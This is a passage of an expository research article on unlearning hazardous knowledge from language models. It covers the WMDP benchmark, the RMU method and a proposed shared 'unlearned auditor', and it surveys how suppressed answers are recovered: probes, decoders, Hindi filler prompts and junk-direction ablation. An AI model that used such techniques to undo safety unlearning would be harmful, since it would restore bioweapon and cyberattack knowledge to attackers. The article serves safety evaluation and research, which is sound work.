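# Hazardous knowledge left in unlearned AI models and its use for detecting hazards

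## Unlearned auditors, the WMDP benchmark and representation misdirection

Machine unlearning refers to techniques for altering an AI model after training so that it no longer shows certain chosen knowledge. Most early work on it came out of privacy law, where a developer has to remove a person's data from a model already trained on it once that person withdraws consent. More recently, researchers have applied unlearning to dangerous knowledge, such as how to develop biological weapons or break into computer systems. The altered system is called an *unlearned model*, and it might be used to inspect other AI systems.

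Suppose two governments agree that their AI developers will not train models on material about enhancing pathogens, and each wants to check the other's compliance. Neither will give foreign virologists and engineers access to its best models, so they agree to share an AI inspector. It runs in a sealed facility, examines a developer's training data and its models' answers, and reports whether it found pathogen-related content. A system with expert knowledge of virology would also be able to advise on weapons, and both sides can reach the facility. They therefore remove the dangerous knowledge from the inspector before it starts work, which makes it an *unlearned auditor*.

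The two governments need an auditor that can recognise hazardous material but that nobody can get to explain it. Completely erasing the hazardous knowledge might prevent anyone from recovering it, but might also leave the auditor unable to recognise hazards, and so possibly useless. If unlearning only hides the knowledge, the auditor might still recognise hazards, but someone might also be able to recover the knowledge from it.

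An unlearned auditor combines two ideas that appear separately in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The first is an "evaluations bot" that both sides of an agreement build together and trust. Properly evaluating a model may take repeated experiments and further training, with direct access to its weights (the numbers set by training), and a government would hesitate to give a rival's staff that much access. Scher and Thiergart rate confidential work by AI systems of this kind as moderately feasible and one to four years away, but warn that a system capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy. It would also have to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) better than current systems do. The second idea is unlearning, which they list as a way to reduce a model's capabilities in a dangerous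 domain, though they consider current techniques insufficient.

A shared inspector would be unusual between two parties. In a dataset of arms-control treaties, AMC Insights (2026) found that bilateral agreements have the parties inspect each other 95% of the time, while multilateral ones use an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases. Other proposals for AI verification mostly restrict what information the inspector can release. A post on the forum LessWrong, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, considers replacing the human intermediary with a trusted computer, and another, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, describes a secure environment that releases only a disclosure in a format agreed beforehand. Unlearning would limit the hazardous knowledge in the inspecting model itself, which matters if the secure environment leaks or one party copies the model's weights.

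Unlearning may also make a model a worse auditor. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that removing knowledge with both good and bad uses can leave blind spots in a model's own safety mechanisms. For example, a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to spot similar ones in a new setting. They did not measure this effect, and no known study has used an unlearned model as an auditor, so every conclusion about auditors is inferred from experiments on unlearned models in general. Most of those experiments use the same benchmark, and many use the same method.

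### Activations, probes and the two sets of text

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. They change with every text, whereas the weights stay the same until someone trains the model further. Each token has a running vector, the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its output. Later layers work only from that sum, so if an early layer adds a large vector, it will disturb the later layers' computations unless one of them cancels it.

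A *linear probe* is a simple way to find out what a model's activations contain. Without changing the model, the researcher runs labelled texts through it, records the activation vector $h$ at some layer, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for one label and low for the other. If the score also sorts new texts correctly, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can detect, though the model may not use it. A probe that fails proves less, since the information could still be present in a more complex form.

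Unlearning needs two collections of text. The *forget set* represents the knowledge to remove, and the *retain set* represents the behaviour that should stay the same. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers have been conflating two problems. The first is a privacy problem, which they would call untraining. Its forget set is a list of particular training examples, its retain set is the rest of the training data, and the ideal result is the model that a developer would have got by training on the retain set alone. The second problem is removing hazardous knowledge, for which they reserve the word unlearning. Its forget set is only a sample of a topic, and the ideal result is a model that never trained on any instance of that topic.

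Even the ideal model may still know some of what is in the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues note that, in the privacy case, a model retrained without certain examples may still get some of them right because it generalises from the rest of its training data. Similarly, an auditor never trained on a paper about enhancing viruses could plausibly still recognise that such a paper is about dangerous viruses, because it would have been trained on a good deal of ordinary medicine and news.

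### The WMDP benchmark

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attacker might use a language model in each field, then wrote questions that such an attacker would run into. For cybersecurity, they followed the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Development cost over $200,000.

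A public list of the most dangerous questions would help attackers, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the most hazardous knowledge. A cyberweapon, for instance, needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, and a question can test knowledge of one of these without describing a weapon. The team immediately dropped any question that domain experts flagged as sensitive. Two further experts judged each question in biology and chemistry, the areas of most concern. Outside lawyers helped assess the whole set against United States export controls.

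WMDP is therefore a proxy in two ways. Its questions stand in for more dangerous ones, and answering questions stands in for being able to help with an attack. Li and colleagues tested the first substitution using 122 sensitive questions that they had removed from the biology part and kept private. Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, but the test is imprecise. With only 122 questions, a score near the guessing level has a standard error of about four percentage points.

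The second substitution is shakier, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A model can pick the right option because it memorised a paper, without understanding how to use the fact. The questions also leave out hazards that appear only in longer, end-to-end tasks, and a fixed list cannot cover new threats. They reason that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine what it has learned, but that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. The inference from a low score seems fair for an ordinary model, but for an unlearned model it assumes what is in dispute, because the model may still have the knowledge while something blocks the answer.

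### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

In the same paper Li and colleagues introduced the method that later work most often examines, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. Most training compares a model's output with the right output. RMU acts on the activations instead. It starts with two copies of the model, one frozen as a reference and one that training will update, and with a choice of one layer, $\ell$. It also needs a direction. The method draws a vector with random entries between 0 and 1, scales it to length one, and keeps this vector $u$ the same throughout. (Since no entry is negative, two vectors drawn this way point in broadly similar directions, with a cosine near 0.75 when there are thousands of dimensions. "Random" does not mean that an outsider could have no idea where $u$ points.)

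The forget loss takes each token $t$ of each text in the forget set and measures how far the updated model's activation at layer $\ell$ lies from a target, $c \cdot u$, where $c$ is a number that sets the target's length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \text{average over forget tokens of } \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

A little algebra shows what this does. Split the activation $h$ into the part that lies along $u$, of size $a = h \cdot u$, and the remainder $h_\perp$, which is perpendicular to it. Then

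$$\lVert h - c\,u \rVert^2 = (a - c)^2 + \lVert h_\perp \rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the component along $u$ up to $c$, and the second shrinks the rest of the activation, $h_\perp$, towards zero. If training drove both terms to zero, every token of every hazardous text would have the same activation at layer $\ell$, which would erase the information about the text, at least from that layer on. But when $c$ is much larger than the original activation, the first term dominates at the start, and the quickest way to reduce the loss is to add a large multiple of $u$ and leave $h_\perp$ mostly unchanged. The activation could then still contain whatever information it had about the text.

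The measurements are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. Li and colleagues found that in a larger model, Yi-34B, the size of the activations on the forget set rose sharply after around 200 training steps. An earlier version of their method, CUT, had steered the model's activations on hazardous text towards a direction meant to resemble a novice's knowledge. When they analysed CUT, they found that its effect came from the larger activations rather than the chosen direction, so they replaced that direction with a random one.

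On its own the forget loss would wreck the model, so a second loss ties it to its old behaviour. The retain loss runs the retain set through both copies and measures the squared distance between their activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \text{average over retain tokens of } \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2$$

The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

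where $\alpha$ sets how much the old behaviour counts. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used $\ell = 7$, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. For Yi-34B the values were 15, 300 and 350, and for Mixtral-8x7B, the third model, 7, 300 and 1600. Both losses look at layer $\ell$ only, and training changes only layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$. Within those it changes only the MLPs, the sub-networks that process each token by itself. To remove two subjects, the training alternates between them, one update on biology and the next on cybersecurity.

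The biology forget set consists of the research papers from which the team had drawn WMDP questions. The cybersecurity set consists of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that a language model had rated as detailed offensive material. RMU never trains on the WMDP questions themselves, so a fall in the score has to come from generalisation. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also gathered harmless biology and computing texts for this, but RMU worked better when the forget and retain sets were clearly different. With Wikitext, nothing in training separates hazardous virology from ordinary virology, and accuracy on harmless neighbouring subjects falls too.

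Together, the two losses require the same weights to push activations towards $c \cdot u$ on one kind of text and leave them alone on another. The weights can do that only if the updated layers compute something that differs between the two kinds. RMU therefore seems to train a crude detector of forget-set material into the model. This is an inference from the form of the losses, but Barez and colleagues cite an analysis that is consistent with it, attributing much of RMU's effect to noise that the model injects along a *junk direction* when it processes harmful text. It is unclear how fine the detector's distinctions are, since telling virology papers from encyclopaedia articles would be enough to satisfy the losses.

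RMU changes only three layers of a model. Training leaves the other layers as they were, and whatever they store about viruses or exploits is still there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, because so few layers change, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The two governments could not check by reading the weights either, since *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) lists among RMU's limitations that nobody can interpret the changes it makes. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes a related criticism, that methods of this family disturb activations without regard to which features they affect.

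RMU does lower scores. The table gives accuracies before and after, in per cent. MMLU is a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The chemistry column serves as a rough control because Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge. They were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry (not a target) | MMLU |
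|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 55.2 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The three older methods that the team tried on Zephyr-7B did much worse than RMU. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, left accuracy at 43.8% and lowered the MMLU score by seven points. Linear probes trained on the RMU models to pick the right option did only slightly better than guessing.

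The "near random" biology scores are still well above chance. With 1,273 questions, the standard error around 25% is about 1.2 points, while Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% and Mixtral 34.0%. Some of that excess may reflect knowledge that survived unlearning, and some may come from questions that a good test-taker can narrow down without knowing any virology. The scores alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

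RMU is still a common point of comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a newer method, UUE, only with RMU, on Yi-34B and the smaller Llama-3-8B, again with Wikitext as the retain set. It reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores for UUE. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and a government would presumably want a stronger model as its inspector. The figures above do not establish that RMU would behave the same way in a stronger model.

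Two other techniques often appear alongside RMU. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to give forget-set text a lower probability than the original model did. Its loss is bounded below, which makes it less likely to ruin the model. Refusal training teaches a model to answer sensitive questions with a fixed reply such as "I don't know", without trying to remove the underlying knowledge.

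### Recognising a hazard and answering a question

Li and colleagues give a sample question that asks which of four mutations often arises in a certain stretch of poliovirus RNA as the virus adapts to growing in cell culture. Most readers can't answer it, but they can tell that it is about altering or growing a dangerous virus. *Hazard recognition* is telling that a text concerns hazardous material, without necessarily knowing the answers. *Answer recovery* is getting an unlearned model to answer such questions correctly again.

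A model that guesses at every WMDP question could, in principle, still flag all of them as hazardous, and a model that answers them all correctly might flag none if nobody had set it up to do so. WMDP measures only the answers, so a fall in Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% doesn't directly show whether the model still detects that a question is about virology. Chance accuracy also differs between the two tasks. It is 25% on WMDP's four-option questions, but 50% on a test that asks whether a text is hazardous when half the texts are.

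Recognition also comes in degrees. The word "poliovirus" is enough to place the sample question in virology, but not to distinguish a vaccine study from an attempt to make a virus more harmful, because both would use much the same vocabulary. Telling them apart may require some of the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. An auditor that flagged all virology would be easy to build but would give its owners far too many false alarms.

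Whether someone can recover answers from an unlearned model depends on their access to it. Li and colleagues considered an adversary who sees only the outputs of a model whose weights a company keeps private. They ran an automated search for adversarial text to append to a prompt, using one reworded question from biology and one from cybersecurity. The search broke the refusals of the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500, though two prompts are thin evidence. A jointly owned auditor would also face adversaries with more access, since both governments would have helped to build it and either might hold a copy.

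To compare attempts at recovery across models, it helps to ask what share of the lost accuracy comes back. This is the *gap recovered*:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{original}}$ is the accuracy before unlearning, $A_{\text{unlearned}}$ the accuracy after unlearning, and $A_{\text{after}}$ the accuracy after an intervention to recover the answers. A value of 0 means that the intervention did nothing, and 100% means that it undid the unlearning. For example, unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on biology by 32.5 points, to 31.2%. An intervention that raised it to 50% would recover 18.8 of those points, or 58% of the gap. For Yi-34B, which fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, reaching 50% would recover only 43% of the gap.

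The measure is sensitive to noise when the gap is small. Zephyr-7B lost only 15.8 points on cybersecurity, so a single point of noise shifts the result by more than six percentage points. The measure also doesn't distinguish residue, the information that unlearning left behind, from new learning. If the intervention involves showing the model hazardous texts or correct answers, part of the recovered accuracy may be new learning. Separating the two requires a control, such as giving the same treatment to a model that never saw the material.

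## Experiments that read answers from the activations

An unlearned model that gives wrong answers might still compute the right ones internally. Anyone with a copy of the auditor could then read them from its activations without changing the model. Probes do recover forgotten knowledge this way for some unlearning methods, as writers on unlearning often claim. For RMU, three groups tried probes on multiple-choice questions and recovered almost nothing. The one positive result comes from a newer kind of probe that writes out its answers.

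### Linear probes on multiple-choice questions

Li and colleagues ran the first of these tests because unlearning might leave the knowledge in a model and only keep it out of the answers. They used a four-way linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the activations for each of the letters A to D and picks the letter with the highest sum. They trained the probe on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions, tested it on the other half, and repeated this at every layer. The probe did only slightly better than guessing in both subjects, on both Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B.

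That experiment used CUT, the predecessor of RMU. Li and colleagues concluded that CUT does more than superficially hide information, and the later version of their paper makes the same claim about probes for RMU. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) have since confirmed it in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They trained linear probes on the original Zephyr-7B and on its RMU version, and the probes retrieved nothing meaningful from the RMU version. The comparison with the original matters because a probe that fails on both models may simply be inadequate.

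The test has limited power. The probe is trained on half of the biology questions, about 640, but each of its four weighted sums has 4,096 weights on Zephyr-7B. With so many more weights than examples, a probe can usually fit its training questions perfectly even if the activations contain no answers, so only the score on the other half counts. The probe may also miss a weak signal because it has too few training examples. With about 640 test questions, the standard error for a score near chance (25%) is 1.7 percentage points, so a score slightly above chance at one layer could easily be noise.

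### The logit lens

The logit lens avoids training altogether. In a transformer's last step, a matrix $W$ turns the final residual stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer $\ell$. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores are

$$z^{(\ell)} = W h^{(\ell)},$$

and for a multiple-choice question the researcher compares the entries for A, B, C and D. Since nothing is fitted, the method can't pick up answers from training examples. But it finds an answer only if the layer already represents it in the form that the last step uses, whereas a linear probe can look in any direction.

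In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to read answers to the biology questions after every layer of four versions of Zephyr-7B. These were the original model, the RMU model published by Li and colleagues, and two models that Łucki and Wei's team trained on questions GPT-4 had written from the WMDP texts, one with NPO and the other with refusal training.

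In the original model, the right answers were readable with the logit lens at layer 19 of 32. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the score at the best layer in the third column. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Normal output | Logit lens, best layer | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 66.2 | |
| RMU | 29.9 | 31.8 | 6% |
| NPO | 29.5 | 38.6 | 26% |
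| Refusal training | 27.9 | 48.2 | 56% |

The figure for refusal training is uncertain. Łucki and colleagues give 48.2% in their results but 56% in their discussion, and they report 50.7% for prompts in the model's chat format. By any of these figures, answers are easier to read from the activations of the refusal-trained model than from those of the other two altered versions. Refusal training seems to let the model compute the answer and to change the reply only in the last layers.

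The RMU result is close to a complete failure. The gain of 1.9 points is not much more than the standard error of 1.3, and it is inflated by picking the best of 32 layers after seeing all the scores. There was no gain in the chat format. The evidence on NPO is mixed. The gain shrank from nine points to about two in the chat format, and on the cybersecurity questions the logit lens did worse than the model's normal output (29.6% versus 32.7%). The refusal-trained model scored 39.2% on those questions, fairly close to the original model's 42.7%.

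Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning removes knowledge from the residual stream more effectively than refusal training does. However, they also argue that unlearning methods mostly obscure knowledge that the weights still hold.

### Models that do reveal their answers

Probes can recover unlearned knowledge after some other unlearning methods. Lynch and colleagues (2024) studied a model that earlier researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. According to Łucki and colleagues, probing extracted knowledge from the unlearned model and the original at comparable rates. The unlearning method was different and the subject was much less technical, so the result doesn't apply to RMU and virology.

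Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama-3 families. They rewrote the WMDP biology questions as poems and conversations, translated them, removed technical terms, and put irrelevant text in front of them. Most of these changes made little difference. The surprising exception was adding Hindi placeholder text, the kind designers use to fill a page, when the model had been unlearned with a method called Erasure of Language Memory (ELM).

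Putting the Hindi text in front raised the score of the ELM version of Zephyr-7B from about 30% to 57.3%, closing about three quarters of the gap to the original model's 66.5%. Linear probes on its activations also became accurate. The same text raised the ELM version of Mistral-7B from 28.9% to 47.2%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 34.5% to 59.2%. English and Latin filler raised the ELM version of Zephyr only to about 39%. Jang and colleagues don't know why Hindi works so well, but suggest that the way the model splits the text into tokens may disrupt the suppression.

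The Hindi passage contains no biology, so it can't have supplied the answers. ELM must have left much of the knowledge in the weights, but probing the model on plain questions alone would have missed it.

Adding the Hindi text barely changed the score of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which was 30.7% without it and 30.1% with it. The probes still found nothing meaningful. Jang and colleagues' evidence does not establish their claim that RMU removes knowledge robustly, because they only varied the prompt and probed the activations. Łucki and colleagues recovered the answers from the same published RMU model by other means.

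Jang and colleagues also help explain why RMU models score a little above 25%. Given the plain questions, the RMU model began its reply with one of the four letters only 37% of the time, and 39% of those answers were right. On the remaining questions, the highest-scoring of the four letters was right 25% of the time, the same as guessing. The leftover accuracy therefore seems to come from questions on which the model still behaves normally, not from those on which it produces gibberish. The questions it handles normally may contain less of whatever sets off the disruption, or they may just be easier.

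### A probe that writes out its answers

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that multiple-choice probes underestimate how much knowledge remains after unlearning. A model can fail a multiple-choice question just by ranking a wrong letter above the right one at one token position. Its activations could still contain enough information to state the answer in words.

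Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore trained a decoder for each layer, starting from a copy of the unlearned model's output layer, and kept the unlearned model fixed. They trained each decoder on 80% of the questions and their correct answers, then tested it on the other 20%. To answer a question, the model processes the text up to layer $\ell$, and the decoder produces the next token from the activations there. These steps repeat, with each new token added to the text, until the answer is complete.

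For WMDP biology, the researchers removed the answer options, had the decoder reply freely, and used a language model to grade each reply on a four-level scale for how much hazardous knowledge it revealed. They tested four unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. RMU did best on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, where lower accuracy is better, with 31.2% against 42.5% for NPO and 41.6% for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. The ranking changed with the decoder, and RMU leaked substantially more than expected from its multiple-choice score. For NPO, SimNPO and the fourth method, GradDiff, the models' normal output was graded close to zero, but the decoder still extracted substantial hazardous content from their activations.

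The same pattern appeared for less dangerous material. On TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, almost all the methods left more information in the small Llama model's activations than in its output. The team also tested Llama-2-7B on news articles. When asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the NPO model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. This example illustrates the pattern but is weak evidence by itself, since a decoder that guesses plausible years will sometimes be right.

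Reisizadeh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why output and activations can come apart. The output layer computes the scores $Wh + b$ from the last activation $h$. Suppose there is a direction $v$ such that every entry of $Wv$ equals the same number $\lambda$. Moving the activation a distance $s$ along $v$ changes the scores to

$$W(h + s v) + b = (Wh + b) + s\lambda\,\mathbf{1},$$

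where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Every token's score goes up by $s\lambda$. The model's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so its output stays exactly the same. A probe, however, could read $s$. If $s$ encodes the answer, the activations contain it but the output never shows it.

The argument also extends to directions that affect the output only slightly. It shows that a model could hide information this way, but not that any unlearning method causes it to. It also fits RMU poorly, because RMU leaves the output layer unchanged and disrupts the model much earlier. The two formal bounds are hard to compare because only the bound on the output holds the prompt fixed. The case for residue in RMU models therefore rests on the decoder experiment.

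### Why the decoder and the linear probes disagree

The decoder has far more capacity than a linear probe. On Zephyr-7B, a four-way probe has about 16,000 weights, while an output layer for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 131 million. The decoder also receives new activations from the unlearned model after every word it writes, whereas a linear probe reads them only once, at the end of the question. If the first few words are roughly right, they may lead the model's lower layers to produce something relevant.

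The scoring also differs. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, and partial knowledge of a fact may not be enough to choose between four similar options. A grader can give partial credit for an answer in words, which might reveal knowledge that the multiple-choice test misses but might also reward an answer that merely sounds like virology. A decoder could learn the style and vocabulary of such answers without getting any particular fact from the model. So the two results don't really contradict each other. An RMU model's answers could be impossible to read as letters but partly recoverable as text, or the decoder could be supplying some of the content.

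Training a probe on forgotten answers can teach it those answers. The decoder experiment trains its probe on about 1,000 hazardous questions with their correct answers. Testing on different questions rules out simple memorisation, but the probe could still learn a fact from a training question and use it on a test question. Li and colleagues wrote the biology questions from a collection of research papers, so two questions might depend on the same fact. Multiple-choice probes can also learn the question writers' habits, for instance if they tend to make correct options longer.

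The right control is a model that never learned the material. A *data-filtered model*, trained from the start without the hazardous texts, would be suitable if it otherwise resembled the unlearned one. Researchers would train the same kind of probe on it, with the same questions and the same split, and compare:

$$\text{evidence of residue} = S_{\text{unlearned}} - S_{\text{never learned}},$$

where $S$ is the probe's score on the test questions. Suppose that a decoder got 40% of answers right from an unlearned model and 35% from a data-filtered one. Most of its success would then come from its own training or from general knowledge, and only the remaining five points would count as evidence that unlearning left something behind. Keeping all questions from the same paper on one side of the split would help as well.

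Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such control. It would have been easy to run for TOFU, because its authors are fictional and a model that hasn't trained on their profiles has no information about them. Without the control, the results show that a trained decoder can produce forgotten content with the help of an unlearned model's activations, but not how much of that content came from the model. This objection doesn't apply to the negative results for RMU, because learning some answers during training would have raised the linear probes' scores, which were low.

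### What a failed probe shows

A probe can only find an answer that the model has computed. In the original Zephyr-7B, the answer was readable at layer 19, and RMU changes the earlier layers 5 to 7. The original model has probably not computed the answer by those layers, so a probe there may find nothing. The later layers that normally produce the answer keep their original weights, but their input now contains a large disruptive vector, which may stop them from retrieving the fact.

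We would therefore expect probes to fail on RMU whether it had erased the knowledge or only prevented the later layers from using it. This explanation is inferred from where the changes are, but other results support it. The ELM models seemed to have lost the knowledge until the Hindi text brought it back. Łucki and colleagues restored the RMU model's original accuracy by removing certain directions from its activations, which leaves the weights unchanged and gives the model no new information about biology.

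Even a model trained to defeat probes may retain knowledge it was meant to forget. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose PARS, which trains the unlearned model against decoders at several layers so that they can't reconstruct the forgotten text. On the news articles, PARS reduced a measure of word-for-word recall from 56.3 to 0.9, but 75 steps of retraining on a small part of the forget set raised it to 26.8, though some of that increase may be new learning. They did not test PARS on WMDP.

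If a probe can read hazardous answers from an unlearned auditor's activations and the control can't, that would be good evidence that the answers remain in the model. A failed linear probe shows only that the answers aren't linearly readable at the layers tested, with the prompts used. The weights may still hold them, and the activations may still reveal that a text is hazardous, which a probe for answers doesn't test.

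## Experiments that remove the suppression from the activations

If a large disruptive vector stops an RMU model from answering hazardous questions, removing that vector should bring the answers back. If RMU has erased the knowledge, removing the vector might restore fluent text but not correct answers. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai ran this test on Zephyr-7B in 2024, and other researchers have since repeated it on several models. Removing a single direction from an RMU model's activations has restored between 57% and 74% of the accuracy lost on the WMDP biology questions. Removing a separate direction at each layer of Zephyr-7B restored all of the lost accuracy.

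### The junk direction

Arditi and Chughtai gave the same hazardous prompts to the original Zephyr-7B and its published RMU version, then compared the two models' activations at the last token of each prompt. The activations began to differ sharply at the input to layer 8. Their norm (length) also jumped there in the RMU model, so it might help detect hazardous prompts. The jump is expected there because RMU's training targets layer 7 in this model, and the output of layer 7 is the input to layer 8.

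When asked to name a mutation that makes influenza resistant to the drug oseltamivir, the original model named one, while the RMU model wrote "The" and then little except blank lines. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that the RMU model mostly works by adding a large vector to the residual stream when the text is hazardous. The vector points in roughly the same direction each time, which is the junk direction.

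The rest of the residual stream is still there, but later layers struggle to use it. One likely reason is that each layer of Zephyr-7B rescales its input to a standard size. Write the activation as $h_\perp + a\hat{u}$, where $\hat{u}$ is the junk direction, $a$ is the amount of junk and $h_\perp$ is everything else. Rescaled to length one, it becomes

$$\frac{h_\perp + a\hat{u}}{\sqrt{\lVert h_\perp \rVert^2 + a^2}} .$$

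If $a$ is ten times the length of $h_\perp$, the useful part shrinks to about a tenth of its normal size, and the junk makes up nearly all of what the next layer receives.

### Estimating and removing the direction

To estimate the junk direction, Arditi and Chughtai averaged each model's activations over a set of hazardous prompts and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \text{mean}(h_{\text{RMU}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{original}}), \qquad \hat{u} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert} .$$

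*Direction ablation* then removes the component of each activation that lies along $\hat{u}$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u} .$$

Suppose that RMU did nothing except add junk, so that $h_{\text{RMU}} = h_{\text{original}} + s\hat{u}$ for some amount $s$ that varies from text to text. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$h' = h_{\text{original}} - (h_{\text{original}} \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u} .$$

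The amount of junk $s$ cancels, so its value isn't needed. The result is the original activation without its component along $\hat{u}$, a loss of one dimension out of 4,096.

Arditi and Chughtai estimated one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity, and removed both from the activations throughout the RMU model. Editing the weights so that the model can't write along those directions has the same effect. The model's activations became much more like the original model's, and its text became coherent again. Removing the directions closed about 71% of the gap between the two models on the biology questions and about 45% on the cybersecurity questions.

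Direction ablation gives cleaner evidence of leftover knowledge than further training does, because it adds no new information to the weights. It removes the same direction from the activations for every question, so it can't supply the separate answers to 1,273 biology questions. Łucki and colleagues make the same argument for all of their methods that leave the weights unchanged, including attacks that recover much of the lost accuracy through the prompt alone.

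Ablation can show that the knowledge is still in the model, but not that it is gone. If ablation fails, the knowledge may be gone, but the researchers may also have removed the wrong direction, or the unlearning method may have spread the suppression over many directions.

### A separate direction for each layer

The junk can point in different directions at different layers, because later layers process it along with everything else. Łucki and colleagues therefore estimated a separate direction at every layer of Zephyr-7B, using the mean difference between the original and altered models' activations on their GPT-4-written questions. They then removed each direction at its layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions, and the gap recovered is calculated from the other figures.

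| Method | Biology, before ablation | Biology, after ablation | Gap recovered | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 64.7 | 101% | 57.1 → 57.3 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 45.1 | 45% | 52.1 → 45.6 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 50.7 | 62% | 49.7 → 46.7 |

The RMU model slightly outscored the original, but the difference is well within the margin of error. When the team removed only one direction across all layers, as Arditi and Chughtai had done, accuracy rose to 54.2%, recovering 70% of the gap, very close to the earlier result of 71%. On cybersecurity, the per-layer version raised the RMU model from 27.7% to 41.6%, compared with 42.6% for the original. This recovered 93% of the gap, about twice as much as Arditi and Chughtai did.

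Removing the directions at layers 5, 6 and 7 was enough to recover all the biology accuracy, and removing them at layer 7 alone brought it to 56.7%. RMU had changed only these three layers, so the later ones seem to work normally once the directions are removed from their input. In another test, the team set 0.9% of the RMU model's weights to zero, choosing weights that seemed to matter for hazardous text but not for MMLU. Biology accuracy rose to 54.0%. This method changes the weights, but only by deleting some of them.

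Łucki and colleagues take NPO's result as a sign of deeper unlearning. They may be right, but ablation also damaged the NPO model's general ability, so its biology score after ablation could understate the knowledge left in its weights. In the cybersecurity tests, removing a direction at every layer reduced the NPO model's MMLU score to chance. Removing one direction at layer 15 did much less harm but raised cybersecurity accuracy only from 32.7% to 35.0%. Ablation may be a poor test for NPO, which has no single target vector and so no obvious direction to remove.

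All these estimates need the original model, and anyone who has the original can ask it the hazardous questions directly. Łucki and colleagues therefore tried a version that uses only the unlearned model, comparing its activations on hazardous questions with those on harmless text. Biology accuracy rose to 52.5% when the harmless text was Wikipedia articles and to 54.6% when it was MMLU questions, which closed 72% of the gap. The MMLU score fell by three to five points. If an unlearned auditor behaved like this model, someone who could alter its activations while it ran could recover much of the hazardous knowledge even if the original had been deleted.

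### Lowering the score without removing the knowledge

Other experiments run in the opposite direction. They add a vector to a working model's activations and check whether that is enough to bring its score down to chance. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, trained Zephyr-7B with a variant of RMU whose target on hazardous text is

$$h_{\text{original}} + c\,v ,$$

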